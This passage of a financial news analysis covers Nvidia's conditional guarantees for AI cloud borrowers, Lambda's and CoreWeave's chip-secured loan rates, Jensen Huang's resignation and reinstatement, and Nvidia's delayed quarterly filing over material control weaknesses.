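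On the November earnings call, Kress set out conditions for the support. Technopolis News reported that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and compute purchases are under way. If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. Kress called this a clarification of existing terms, not a policy change.

Her description fits the August contract, which already left most of the construction risk with SB Energy and its lenders.

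The conditions could still create a problem for a weaker borrower. A lender may want Nvidia's promise before committing money, while Nvidia wants to see the financing before its promise applies. The parties can solve this by signing everything at once, with each contract taking effect only if the others do. But a company that can't find a lender can't use the promise of a future guarantee to pay for land or power in the meantime.

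Requiring customers to have started arranging to buy compute also protects Nvidia, which doesn't take on the risk until then.

Kress also said Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it would help with financing. Technopolis News interpreted this as Nvidia becoming more selective. Greater selectivity could matter more to AI clouds than the conditions, because a company that Nvidia declines to support has to persuade lenders on the strength of its own customers.

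### What lenders charged in the autumn

In October, after the August announcement, the AI cloud company Lambda took out a $1 billion loan secured on chips. It paid 6.78%, compared with about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of CoreWeave's March loan. The two loans had similar ratings, and both relied on investment-grade customers.

Lambda therefore paid almost 0.9 of a percentage point more than CoreWeave, or about $9 million a year on $1 billion. A good credit rating did not guarantee the interest rate CoreWeave had obtained with Meta as its customer. Lenders had not necessarily become more cautious about chips in general, because Lambda is a smaller company, its loan may have had different protections, and interest rates across the economy could have changed in the seven months between the two deals.

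CoreWeave has ruled out more unsecured debt for now, so any new borrowing would have to be secured by assets such as equipment and customer contracts. If other AI clouds made the same choice, the platforms would have more potential borrowers, and investors would have to buy more of the same kind of debt.

Nvidia's shares fell more than 36% in the month before its November results, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). Nvidia's ability to keep its promises to lenders depends on its cash and profits, which had grown, and not directly on its share price.

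### Huang's resignation and return

Much of the fall in Nvidia's shares came during a leadership crisis. The company's independent directors began investigating Huang on 8 November, and Nvidia announced his resignation as president and chief executive on 12 November. Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, attributed the resignation to conduct in Huang's personal life that did not meet Nvidia's standards, as Kerravala reported.

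*Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reported that the directors were examining Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought Nvidia's chips. They wanted to know whether the relationship broke American law or Nvidia's policies.

Kress became interim chief executive and continued as chief financial officer. On 17 November Jones said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board said information from the American government had left it confident that Huang posed no risk to national security (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). Kress remained chief financial officer (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation*, 2026).

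Kress said Nvidia was not withdrawing from financing AI, and she did not present her 11 days in charge as a break with Huang's financing policy. Technopolis News suggested that the looser dealmaking under Huang might be ending, but he returned five days after the article appeared. The article also cited reports that Kress had resisted some of his more ambitious deals and had cut the proposed Ohio guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. The Wall Street Journal had earlier linked the smaller guarantee to investors' concerns about the risk. Both accounts could be true, since Kress, as finance chief, could have cited those concerns to argue for a smaller guarantee.

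### The missing quarterly report

Nvidia usually files its quarterly report on the day it announces results. In November it said only that the report would follow in "the coming weeks". On 1 December Kress told a UBS conference that Nvidia was "well into completing" it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). On 4 December Nvidia told the American securities regulator that it could not file on time. This was the first quarterly deadline it had missed since 2006.

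The reason was material weaknesses in its financial controls. These are flaws serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed, but they don't by themselves mean that any published figure is wrong. Dina quoted Nvidia's explanation that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Senior managers had also failed to report relationships that company policy required them to disclose.

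By then the investigation had widened to include possible breaches of export rules and Huang's relationships with employees. It also covered Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former sales chief, and his relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The subjects Dina listed do not include Nvidia's financing of its customers.

Nvidia also said that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assessments of its controls, or on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). This may matter to lenders who accept a promise from Nvidia, because the cost of residual-value support depends on its managers' estimates of what used equipment will be worth. Lenders can still demand their own checks, and Nvidia's cash is easier to verify than a forecast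 of chip prices.

Nvidia plans to file the report within the five-day extension that the rules allow, which ends on 9 December. If it does, the regulator will treat the report as on time. If it files later, Nvidia could lose access to a shortened process for selling bonds to the public, at a time when more of its customers' lenders want its backing.
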